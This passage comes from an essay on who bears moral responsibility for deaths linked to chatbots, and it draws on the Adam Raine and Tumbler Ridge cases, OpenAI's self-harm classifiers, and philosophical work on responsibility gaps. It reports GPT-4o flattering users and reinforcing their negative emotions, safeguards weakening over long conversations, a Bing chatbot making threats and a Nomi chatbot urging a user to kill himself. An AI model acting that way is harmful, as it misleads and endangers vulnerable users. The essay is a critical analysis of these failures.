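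That remark comes from an interview given after the deaths, so hindsight may have sharpened it. But the staff argued about Replika in memos and messages at the time, which hindsight can't have shaped. Krueger's tests reveal little about GPT-4o, a much later model with far more safety training, but they make it hard for the company to claim that nobody had imagined a suicidal person confiding in its software.

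In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it "didn't see as much even a year ago". This may honestly describe what its managers had noticed, but they had not looked very hard. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. After August 2025 the company analysed a sample of conversations and had its estimate within about three months. Nothing suggests that it could not have made a rough count a year earlier.

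In March 2025, shortly before Adam's death, Sam Altman and other company leaders also received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several of his deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behaviour "on our radar". They are only modest evidence against the people who read them, because they described something closer to delusion than to suicide, and the company had only a few weeks to understand a new problem before Adam died.

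### The 377 flagged messages

The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's software scored every message and image their son sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had stored that he was 16 and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

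If that is accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed to see that Adam was in danger. But his scores were stored in a database, and probably nobody at OpenAI had read them, since the company was not searching for users like him. The Raines themselves write that an analysis of his whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that OpenAI never did one.

Individual scores were also unreliable. By April Adam was having more than 300 exchanges a day, and the software was flagging roughly one in a hundred. The last photograph he sent, on the morning he died, scored 0 per cent. A rule that reacted only to single alarming messages would have missed it, but counting flags over several weeks would have identified him long before he sent it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, and that this had let through replies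 they should have blocked.

The flags do not show that any employee knowingly ignored a suicidal boy. They are stronger grounds for blaming whoever decided what should happen after a high score, because that person could have foreseen, without knowing about Adam, that a user with 20 flags in a week might need more than another hotline number.

### The update of April 2025

The clearest evidence of what OpenAI's decision-makers knew before a launch comes from the GPT-4o update that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, and reinforced their negative emotions. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy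 that a model had to pass before release, so it had to decide whether to hold back a popular update based only on these testers' impressions. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI writes that the testers were "hinting at something important". That may be clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, and the testers may well have had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. But employees described more definite concerns to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The messages in that channel would show which account is right. If the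 employees are right, the people who approved the launch had received a specific warning and gave more weight to figures showing that users were more likely to come back every day.

They could also have had better figures. Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

This update came too late to affect Adam Raine, but OpenAI then went back to a version from late March, which he had probably used in the last two weeks of his life. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding. From then on, its leaders knowingly offered hundreds of millions of people a chatbot that their chief executive considered too flattering.

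The withdrawal also indicates how much control the company had. Two days after completing the release, on a Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

### Long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that broke the company's rules. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date.

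It matters a great deal when staff found the weakness. If they had found it by early 2025, anyone who knew of it and had authority over the product should have acted while Adam was still writing. If they found it only after his death, they have an excuse unless they should have looked sooner, and there are good reasons to think they should have. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In long conversations it made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people. A year later OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory and a warm manner, which both made long conversations more likely. Staff could then have seen, without knowing about Adam, that they should test how it responded to a suicidal user on the hundredth message as well as the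 first.

### When staff have read the messages

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) describes how she shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school. The ChatGPT user was the killer, and her victims had not agreed to any terms of use or taken any risk, so we can't use the shooting to judge whether a user's own choice releases the makers from responsibility. It is still useful here because, unlike in Adam Raine's case, people at OpenAI had read what the user wrote.

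Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police and that management decided against it. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirms it considered alerting the police. The company banned the account but concluded that the messages did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

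Someone who has read a user's messages can no longer claim to have known only about users in general. They can ask a colleague for advice, look at earlier conversations or call someone. We can also ask them for their reasons, which we cannot do with a classifier. If a reviewer had spent ten minutes on Adam's chats in March 2025 and closed the file, Adam's parents could blame that reviewer for the decision, and the reviewer would have to defend it.

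However, the reviewers could not know from the messages what Van Rootselaar would do. She attacked the school eight months later, so the danger was arguably not imminent in June. The reviewers had presumably seen other violent fantasies from people who never hurt anyone, and we are now reading hers with the knowledge of what she did. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report about her account in June, or whether it would have prevented an attack the following February. But even before the attack, some of the staff reportedly thought the messages were alarming enough to discuss with the police, so hindsight cannot explain their concern.

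The parties dispute who at OpenAI decided against telling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Kwon has called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the suits. In December a judge ordered the company to make the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT public, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The conversations should help show how alarming her messages were, but not who made the decision. An employee who argued for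 a referral to the police and was overruled has a good defence, but the manager who refused it needs a better reason than the wording of a threshold the company chose itself.

By February 26, sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI had changed that threshold and said its revised rules would have sent these messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. These steps show that no technical obstacle had prevented a referral. They don't prove that the original decision was unreasonable, since people often tighten a reasonable rule after a disaster.

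The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar had a second account that stayed active. OpenAI has confirmed this, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The company has since promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

### What later changes achieved

After the Raines sued, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company began to pass some sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models, which it considered better at following its safety rules. By October more than 170 clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's replies. OpenAI then tested an updated version of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on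 more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category it tested. An automated grader measured how often the replies fully complied with OpenAI's guidelines, and clinicians separately compared a smaller number of replies with GPT-4o's.

| Subject of the conversation | Compliance before the update | Compliance after the update | Reduction in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
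|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The update cut the share of failing answers in conversations about suicide from 23 to 9 per cent. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so ordinary ones should go better. But the company also wrote the guidelines and built the grader. The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement, particularly on delusions, and pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining "failures" may therefore be answers that a good psychiatrist would have given.

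Outside tests broadly support OpenAI's claim of progress. In October 2025 the campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's symptoms. It still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found large improvements in simulated crises, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both groups tested a 2025 model, so their results are weak evidence of how chatbots in late 2026 respond to suicidal users.

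Long conversations remain the hardest problem. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in difficult long exchanges. This is a big improvement, but someone like Adam has many such exchanges. If each of 30 long conversations had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

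The true figure would probably be lower, because OpenAI's test conversations were unusually hard. The company has since given ChatGPT short "safety summaries" that carry signs of danger from one conversation to another. In its tests, they made no noticeable difference to ordinary chats. OpenAI still calls recognizing risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

The updated model was better partly because it was more capable. But much of OpenAI's method was to ask clinicians what a good answer looked like and train the model to give it, which the company could have done in 2023. The model's score on delusions rose from 27 to 92 per cent in a little over two months, which strongly suggests that OpenAI could have changed the earlier behaviour.

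A company can also use its control over a chatbot to make it less cautious. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users 5 per cent by the end of the year. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let people choose a friendlier personality.

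### What it costs to act

Each way of protecting users can also hurt some of them. Refusing to discuss suicide or giving a curt referral can make a user feel rejected. Because suicidal users are a small minority, a system that alerts someone when a user seems suicidal will very often do so by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

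Suppose that a classifier detects 95 per cent of the suicidal users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are suicidal by OpenAI's estimate, and the classifier finds 1,425 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flagged users who are really suicidal is then

1,425/(1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. With 800 million users there would be some nine million flags a week. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

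Sending the police to all those people would be absurd, and it could be dangerous and humiliating. Seek Your Sounds reports OpenAI's concern that a police visit to someone's home can itself cause distress. In August 2025 the company said that it sent threats against others to a small team of reviewers, who could contact the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This distinction is defensible, because a threat to shoot strangers is a much stronger reason to override someone's privacy than a confession of despair, and people may stop confessing despair if they think an officer will read it.

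Privacy is a weaker objection to milder steps. OpenAI can have a person review only users whose flags have been rising for weeks, which would mean far fewer cases. It now lets parents receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to harm themselves. That is a serious intrusion for a teenager whose parents are violent, but it would help many families who don't know anything is wrong. Other precautions involve no human review or loss of privacy. A company can test long conversations before a launch, reward the model less for flattery, or make it refuse practical help to someone who has repeatedly written about wanting to die. The danger of false alarms excuses a company for not calling the police about every sad message, but it isn't a reason to forgo these precautions.

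### Who knew enough, and who could act

The people who gathered the training data and rated single replies never met both conditions, knowledge and control. Krueger and her colleagues had known about this kind of harm since 2020 but could only warn others. Similarly, the team that judged ChatGPT's tone saw the problem with the new version in April 2025, but someone else decided whether to release it.

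OpenAI's executives and the heads of its product and safety work could have changed ChatGPT at any time during the seven months Adam Raine used it. No public evidence so far shows that any of them knew about him. But they had reason to know that suicidal people were confiding in the chatbot and that long conversations could go wrong, and they could have ordered a count of those users and a test of long conversations. If they did neither, their ignorance is a poor excuse, though a somewhat better one for an executive who joined in 2024 and relied on colleagues' assurances than for one who had followed the argument over Replika.

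In the Tumbler Ridge case, the managers who decided in June 2025 not to tell the police knew about a particular user and could have acted. They knew she had written about violence, but whether that was enough depends on messages that are about to become public.

After August 2025, no senior person at OpenAI could plausibly have been unaware of the general danger. By late October the company also had clinicians' findings that the updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer bad answers about suicide than GPT-4o. It nevertheless kept GPT-4o available until February 2026. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that losing it might have hurt them, and the company had arranged for safer models to take over some sensitive conversations. But Bowen Wan's alleged conversations were about giving up a medicine, and might not have triggered a system that looked for signs of distress. Whoever decided to keep GPT-4o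 running that winter knew that it was the more dangerous model and could have switched it off.

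## Are there deaths for which nobody is responsible?

If the allegations about Bowen Wan's death are true, it is plausible to blame whoever kept GPT-4o running that winter. But some philosophers think machines that learn will do harm that we cannot fairly blame on anybody, however thoroughly we investigate. If they are right, there will be some deaths for which nobody is responsible.

### The argument that learning machines create gaps

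The best-known argument for this view comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His examples include an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor until a meeting is over, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. His reasoning has five steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
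2. Some machines keep learning while people use them, so their makers and operators cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. Therefore we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
4. We will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So there is a responsibility gap, and morality and the law will have to deal with it.

People who apply this argument to a chatbot death rely mainly on the second step. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences that Adam Raine received, and nobody could have predicted them by inspecting the model. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) extends Matthias's point to people who consult chatbots about their health, money and relationships. These users feel understood, although no human being is "straightforwardly responsible or answerable" for the advice.

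But the second step fits a chatbot less well than it fits the lift. Matthias is most worried about machines that change during use, because nobody can finish testing them. GPT-4o stayed the same between updates, whatever Adam wrote, and its memory of him was stored text that OpenAI's software supplied along with his messages. Bertina and Shakeri also attribute a chatbot's apparent memory to the product around the model. OpenAI could therefore test a fixed version before releasing it and go back to an older one afterwards.

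The makers also had to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular sentence the model would write. People can be to blame for harms they could not have ruled out. A drug company that knows its pill will injure one patient in a thousand is to blame if it hides the figure, even if it doesn't know which patient will be injured. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote. He is right that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work well is no guarantee against errors, but he also allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. This is a large concession, since the Raines' main complaint is about how OpenAI designed and released GPT-4o.

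Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not foresee what it would learn to do. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not choose the target either, and we cannot punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

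Some of this does not carry over to chatbots. A warning from the programmers passes responsibility to an officer whose job is to weigh military risks, whereas OpenAI's terms of use passed the risk to a 16-year-old. And nobody at OpenAI was deciding whom to kill, so the special rules about killing in war don't apply. But Sparrow also holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, who was responsible and what their reasons were, and the Raines could say the same. He accepts that there will be isolated accidents for which nobody is responsible, but objects to weapons that typically have this result. By that standard, one such death would not be a reason to ban chatbots, but regular deaths of this kind might be.

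### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. They think this gap existed before learning machines, because large organizations have always been able to cause harm that no individual member could have predicted or prevented.

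There is probably no such gap in the Raine case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knows that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions. Their reasoning about the manager also applies to one who released GPT-4o without finding out how it treated suicidal people in long conversations. There could still be a gap if OpenAI's records showed that everyone with authority had asked the right questions and received reassuring answers. That seems unlikely, since the company's investigators were not yet looking for users in distress.

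A gap in moral accountability exists when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, for example when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a program suggested a diagnosis. In the Raine case, the gap is partial. Probably nobody at OpenAI can say why GPT-4o wrote one sentence to Adam rather than another, but people there can say why they turned memory on by default, or why they told the model to stay in a conversation about suicide. They explained a good deal about the sycophantic update of April 2025 within about a week. Adam's parents would probably learn more from an account of those decisions than from one of how the model chose its words. If the company withholds that account to protect its secrets or its position in court, it is refusing to explain decisions that it could explain.

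The third gap is in public accountability. Politicians, civil servants and others with a public function owe citizens an explanation of their decisions, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that they will hand those decisions over to software built by private contractors who cannot or will not explain it. OpenAI is a private company, so on this definition there is no public accountability gap in the Raine case. There would be one if a public health service sent depressed teenagers to ChatGPT and could not explain the replies they got.

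Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. A gap in it arises when the people who design or run a system do not recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that the possible harm is not her concern. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. According to the Raines, the company's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, and it seems to have been nobody's job to notice the flags.

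But a gap in active responsibility does not excuse anyone. If the manager ought to have seen her duty, her failure to see it is itself a fault, and a reason to blame her when somebody dies. The gap can therefore be the reason that someone is culpable. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, warns for a related reason against treating the four gaps as parts of one problem. If a lab could explain every sentence its model wrote, that would do a lot for accountability, but there might still be nobody to blame for a death.

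### Are the gaps real?

In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler and colleagues set out two conditions for a responsibility gap. It must seem fitting to hold someone to account for the harm, and there must be nobody we can fittingly hold to account, or nobody we can hold to account as fully as the harm seems to demand. They doubt that new technology has produced any real gaps, and the two conditions rarely hold together. If a lab's managers were careless, we can hold them to account. If everyone took proper care and nobody could have foreseen the harm, we may stop looking for someone to blame, as we do after a landslide.

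*Responsibility Gaps* describes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's answer to the comparison with landslides. He thinks a gap arises only when something with at least a minimal capacity to act does what a human would have been responsible for doing. This explains why a chatbot death feels so different from a death in a natural disaster. If a human counsellor had written to Adam what GPT-4o allegedly wrote, everyone would blame the counsellor, so people expect to find someone to blame when a chatbot writes it. That expectation is natural, but it isn't evidence that anyone did wrong.

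Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Blame is only one way to hold people responsible, and he thinks we can often use others, such as asking for reasons, when blame doesn't fit. A lab's staff can explain a decision even if none of them deserves blame for it. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know what happened, but it is less help to parents who believe that somebody wronged their son, because an explanation does not tell them whom they may resent, or whether they should resent anyone.

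Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges defenders of responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be bad. A person who uses an unpredictable machine recklessly or maliciously is still responsible for the harm, so gaps can occur only when everybody took reasonable care. A few blameless deaths give no one a reason to be careless if careless people are still to blame for the harm they cause. A compensation fund can also pay a family without finding anyone at fault.

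Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would treat intelligent machines the way we treat bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we accept this as long as the risk was as low as the technology allowed and no group bore an unfair share of it.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This argument is mostly about words. A gap can be regrettable and still be worth accepting, just as a failed operation is regrettable even if the surgeon was right to attempt it.

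Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a better answer by asking who decides how much care is reasonable. Engineers have had a long time to agree on standards for bridges, but software whose behaviour depends partly on its users has no settled standards. If the experts set the standard themselves, they may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts have become less willing to let doctors define good medical practice, partly because professional opinion can reflect the profession's interests. The same worry applies to OpenAI, which grades ChatGPT's answers about suicide against its own guidelines, so its staff could meet their own standard every time and still be at fault.

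Königs seems to be right that responsibility gaps occur only in cases of reasonable care, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which cases those are. Companies have an obvious interest in counting more cases as reasonable care.

### Danaher's welcome gaps

John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are desirable. He is thinking of tragic choices, where even the right decision will hurt someone and whoever makes it may suffer for years. *Responsibility Gaps* describes the three responses he considers: pretending that the choice is not tragic, making somebody bear the burden of it, or delegating it, possibly to a machine. Danaher thinks each is sometimes appropriate, and that delegating to a machine can spare people a great deal of anguish even if it leaves nobody responsible for the result.

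A chatbot company faces choices of this kind. When a user hints at suicide, sending someone to her door may save her life, or it may frighten her into never confiding in anyone again. A reviewer who made that decision forty times a day would sometimes be wrong, and might not be able to bear it. Leaving the decision to a classifier would protect the reviewer.

Delegating the choice to a classifier may well be kinder to the staff, and perhaps fairer to users, but somebody still has to set the score at which the classifier acts. That person decides in advance, without seeing any user's face or name, roughly how many users to disturb for each one the system reaches. Danaher's argument also doesn't cover most of what the Raines complain about, because rewarding a model for flattery or failing to test long conversations is not a tragic choice.

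### Gaps that people make

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. First, many people had contributed to the software and the hospital procedures. Second, programmers regarded bugs as inevitable, so a fatal bug looked like bad luck. Third, people could blame the computer. Fourth, software companies claimed ownership of their programs but refused liability for what the programs did.

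All four barriers apply to chatbot deaths. Dozens of OpenAI's staff contributed to its rules. Companies often present invented facts and flattery as inherent to language models, although training can reduce both. OpenAI owns ChatGPT, earns money from it and can change it overnight, but under its terms people use it at their own risk. Nissenbaum thought that such barriers made it harder to hold people accountable, but did not show that nobody was accountable. She thought that better practice and stricter liability could remove much of the difficulty.

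In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call one way of exploiting the barriers "agency laundering". Someone launders their agency when they give a task to a technology and let it stop others from demanding an account of what goes wrong. One of their examples is an algorithm that schools used to evaluate teachers. An administrator who dismisses a teacher because "the score was low" has made a decision, but the teacher ends up disputing the score instead of that decision.

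MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that a chatbot on Nomi, a companion app, had told a user to kill himself. The user was testing the app and was not in danger. When he contacted the company, a representative replied that it cared about suicide awareness but did not want to censor its AI's "thoughts". The company later gave a more serious reason, that crude blocks on sensitive subjects can also do harm. That reason can be debated, but the remark about thoughts makes debate difficult because it presents a choice about training and filters as respect for the AI's freedom of speech. An article published by AIhub argues more generally that appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from the human decisions behind every training run and launch.

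A company can also let a person absorb the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, recounts that the human driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. The driver was at fault, but Elish's point is that the blame falls on the nearest person even if other people designed the arrangement in which that person was likely to fail.

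No employee is present when someone uses a chatbot, so the nearest person to blame is often the user. OpenAI's list of Adam Raine's violations of its terms shifts blame toward him in this way. Blame could also fall on a reviewer who skimmed an alarming chat, or on the amateur who wrote a character on Character.AI.

A manufactured responsibility gap and a real one can look the same to a grieving family, because everyone they ask has an excuse. Löhr, who is mainly concerned with who stands behind a chatbot's promises and statements, insists that a real gap is more than ignorance of who was responsible. Company records could usually show which kind it is. If an employee proposed a safeguard and a manager rejected it to protect engagement, there is no real gap, because the manager is responsible even if the family doesn't know who that is. It would also count against the company if it had controlled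 the model's behaviour when it wanted to. OpenAI's music filter, for example, makes it hard to argue that nobody can control what a model produces.

The dates of documents also matter. If a lab introduced a rule that staff should discuss safety problems by telephone, or began deleting test results after the first lawsuit, its missing records would be evidence that it created the gap in responsibility itself. Records showing that people looked for a danger with methods that could have found it, and found nothing, would be evidence that the gap is real. Outsiders can rarely check this before a court orders the company to hand over its files, so for now it is reasonable to be suspicious when a company says that nobody could have known.

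### Being responsible for there being no one responsible

If someone arranged things so that nobody would be responsible for a death, perhaps that person is responsible after all. Jiang and Naumov call this higher-order responsibility and work out its extent. They add a third factory to their example of the polluted river and let A, B and C decide in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Any one factory's waste is still enough to kill the fish, and a factory is still responsible only if it alone could have guaranteed that the fish would live.

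If only C pollutes the river, C is responsible, because the fish would otherwise have lived. If A holds back and B pollutes, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. C can no longer save them, and B could not have guaranteed their survival, because C might have polluted the river anyway. But B could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any harm, because holding back would have left the decision to C. B is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility, which is called second-order responsibility. If A pollutes the river at the start, A has third-order responsibility, because by holding back it could have ensured that B would be responsible for any later gap.

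Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in turn, and the outcome is one that their choices should have avoided, then at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than n. The proof assumes that at least one combination of choices would have led to an acceptable outcome, so it doesn't imply that anyone is responsible for a landslide that nobody could have prevented.

Whether this proves that somebody is responsible for every chatbot death depends on who counts as one of the people acting. A user who dies by suicide acts last, and could have guaranteed his own survival by not acting. If we include him, he is responsible at the first order every time, and the search for a responsible person ends with him. The result is the same for a calm adult and a delusional man, because the theorem doesn't account for how free or informed a choice was.

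Suppose we leave the user out. Nobody at a lab can guarantee that a user will live, so we have to ask about something the staff control, such as whether the chatbot encourages suicide when a user brings it up. The theorem then applies more naturally, though it still assumes that each person knows what the earlier ones did. At a large lab, an engineer who sets a classifier's threshold may not know what the policy writers agreed the week before.

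Whether higher-order responsibility closes a gap or only moves it depends, I think, on what the higher person could foresee. 

A manager who never has anybody check whether the written rules and the classifier work together could have foreseen that a user might die as a result. She is to blame for the death in the ordinary way, so there was never a gap in responsibility. A different manager has the records of product decisions deleted every month to save money. The deletion puts no user in more danger, but when someone dies, nobody can find out who switched off a safeguard. He is responsible for the family's lack of an answer and owes them an apology for that. He is not responsible for the death, and telling the family about him does not tell them who switched off the safeguard.

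The search for someone responsible can also end without finding anyone. In Jiang and Naumov's example of a conference paper that nobody reviews, the person who assigns the reviewers may fall ill, and perhaps nobody has arranged a replacement. We can then blame whoever should have planned for illness, but each step back takes us to someone who knew less about the paper. At a lab, the last step might lead to a founder who, years earlier, did not think to create a particular post. Nobody yet knew the post was necessary, so the founder may have an excellent excuse.

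Higher-order responsibility is more useful before a death than after one. Jiang and Naumov point out that rules about who gives way at a junction let us say which driver was responsible for a crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to ensure that, for everything important a system does, at least one person understands the system's limits well enough and knows that others may hold them to account for what it does. Anyone who ensures this does what B failed to do.

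### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Perhaps a responsibility gap can also close because somebody volunteers to take responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can become responsible for harm done by an AI system simply by saying so, as they can consent by saying "yes". He rejects a proposal that military commanders should agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does, but he thinks people can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. An executive who tells a family "I will answer for this" then owes them explanations she did not owe before.

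His distinction between blame and answerability matters because nobody can become guilty by volunteering. If the executive did nothing wrong, her announcement cannot change that, and if she did do something wrong, she was already to blame and there was no gap to close. *Responsibility Gaps* raises a similar doubt about a new chief executive who apologizes for something that happened before she arrived. She can express regret and promise to put things right, but it is not clear that she can apologize for conduct she had no part in.

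Kiener treats taking responsibility as something people are able to do, but Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals are required to do it, even if they are not to blame for the harm their systems cause. He thinks people can be morally entangled with the results of their work, much as parents are with what their children do. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window apologizes and pays for it, and the neighbour would think badly of him if he refused because he hadn't broken it himself.

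Goetze's view explains why we would be uneasy about an engineer who read of a death linked to her chatbot and felt only relief that her own code had worked. It is harder to say how many people the view covers. Thousands of employees have some connection to a large model, and letters from all of them would burden the family rather than comfort them. It would make more sense for the people who chose to release the chatbot to speak for the others.

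A duty to answer is also more reliable than a power to answer, because a company that can choose will tend to answer when doing so carries little risk. Its lawyers will usually advise silence, since a frank explanation can become evidence. Sam Altman apologized to Tumbler Ridge more than two months after the shooting, when the company's decision was already public. Thompson warned that such gestures can also cut short the search for people at fault, so they are most valuable after an honest inquiry has found nobody to blame.

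### A careful lab

A hypothetical lab does nearly everything right. Before each release, clinicians pose as people in distress and exchange hundreds of messages with the chatbot. One manager can stop a launch. When users report a fault, staff correct it within days. A 34-year-old woman talks to the chatbot for three weeks about her divorce and trouble sleeping. She never mentions suicide, and the classifiers find nothing. One night she writes that she is worried about her children, and the chatbot replies that children are resilient and that hers will be all right. She dies by suicide the next day. Her sister finds the woman's diary, where she had copied the chatbot's reply and written that she now felt free to go.

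Judging by the diary, the chatbot contributed to her death. But nobody at the lab is to blame, because nobody there knew of any danger to her or neglected a way of finding out, and the reply was a sensible one to send to a worried mother. This isn't a responsibility gap, because there is no reason to think someone ought to be to blame. If a friend had sent the same message, we would try to comfort her and wouldn't think of accusing her.

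The case is harder if the chatbot tells her, with nothing in the conversation to prompt it, that her children would be better off without her. We would certainly blame a friend who wrote that. Suppose that the fault behind the reply appears in one conversation in ten million, and that the lab had tested the model in a million conversations, which is a great many. The chance that the tests would have revealed the fault is

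1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or less than one in ten. The lab's staff were careful and most probably saw nothing. Blame seems called for, and nobody appears to meet the conditions for it.

The executives knew that no test can exclude every dreadful reply, so they knowingly took a risk with people's lives, as does anyone who approves a vaccine. If the chatbot helps a great many people and there was no affordable way to make it safer, releasing it was not wrong, and nobody is to blame for the woman's death. The executives are still responsible in other ways. They chose to release the chatbot and can explain why. They owe her family that explanation, the transcript and, in my view, money, whether or not a court would order it.

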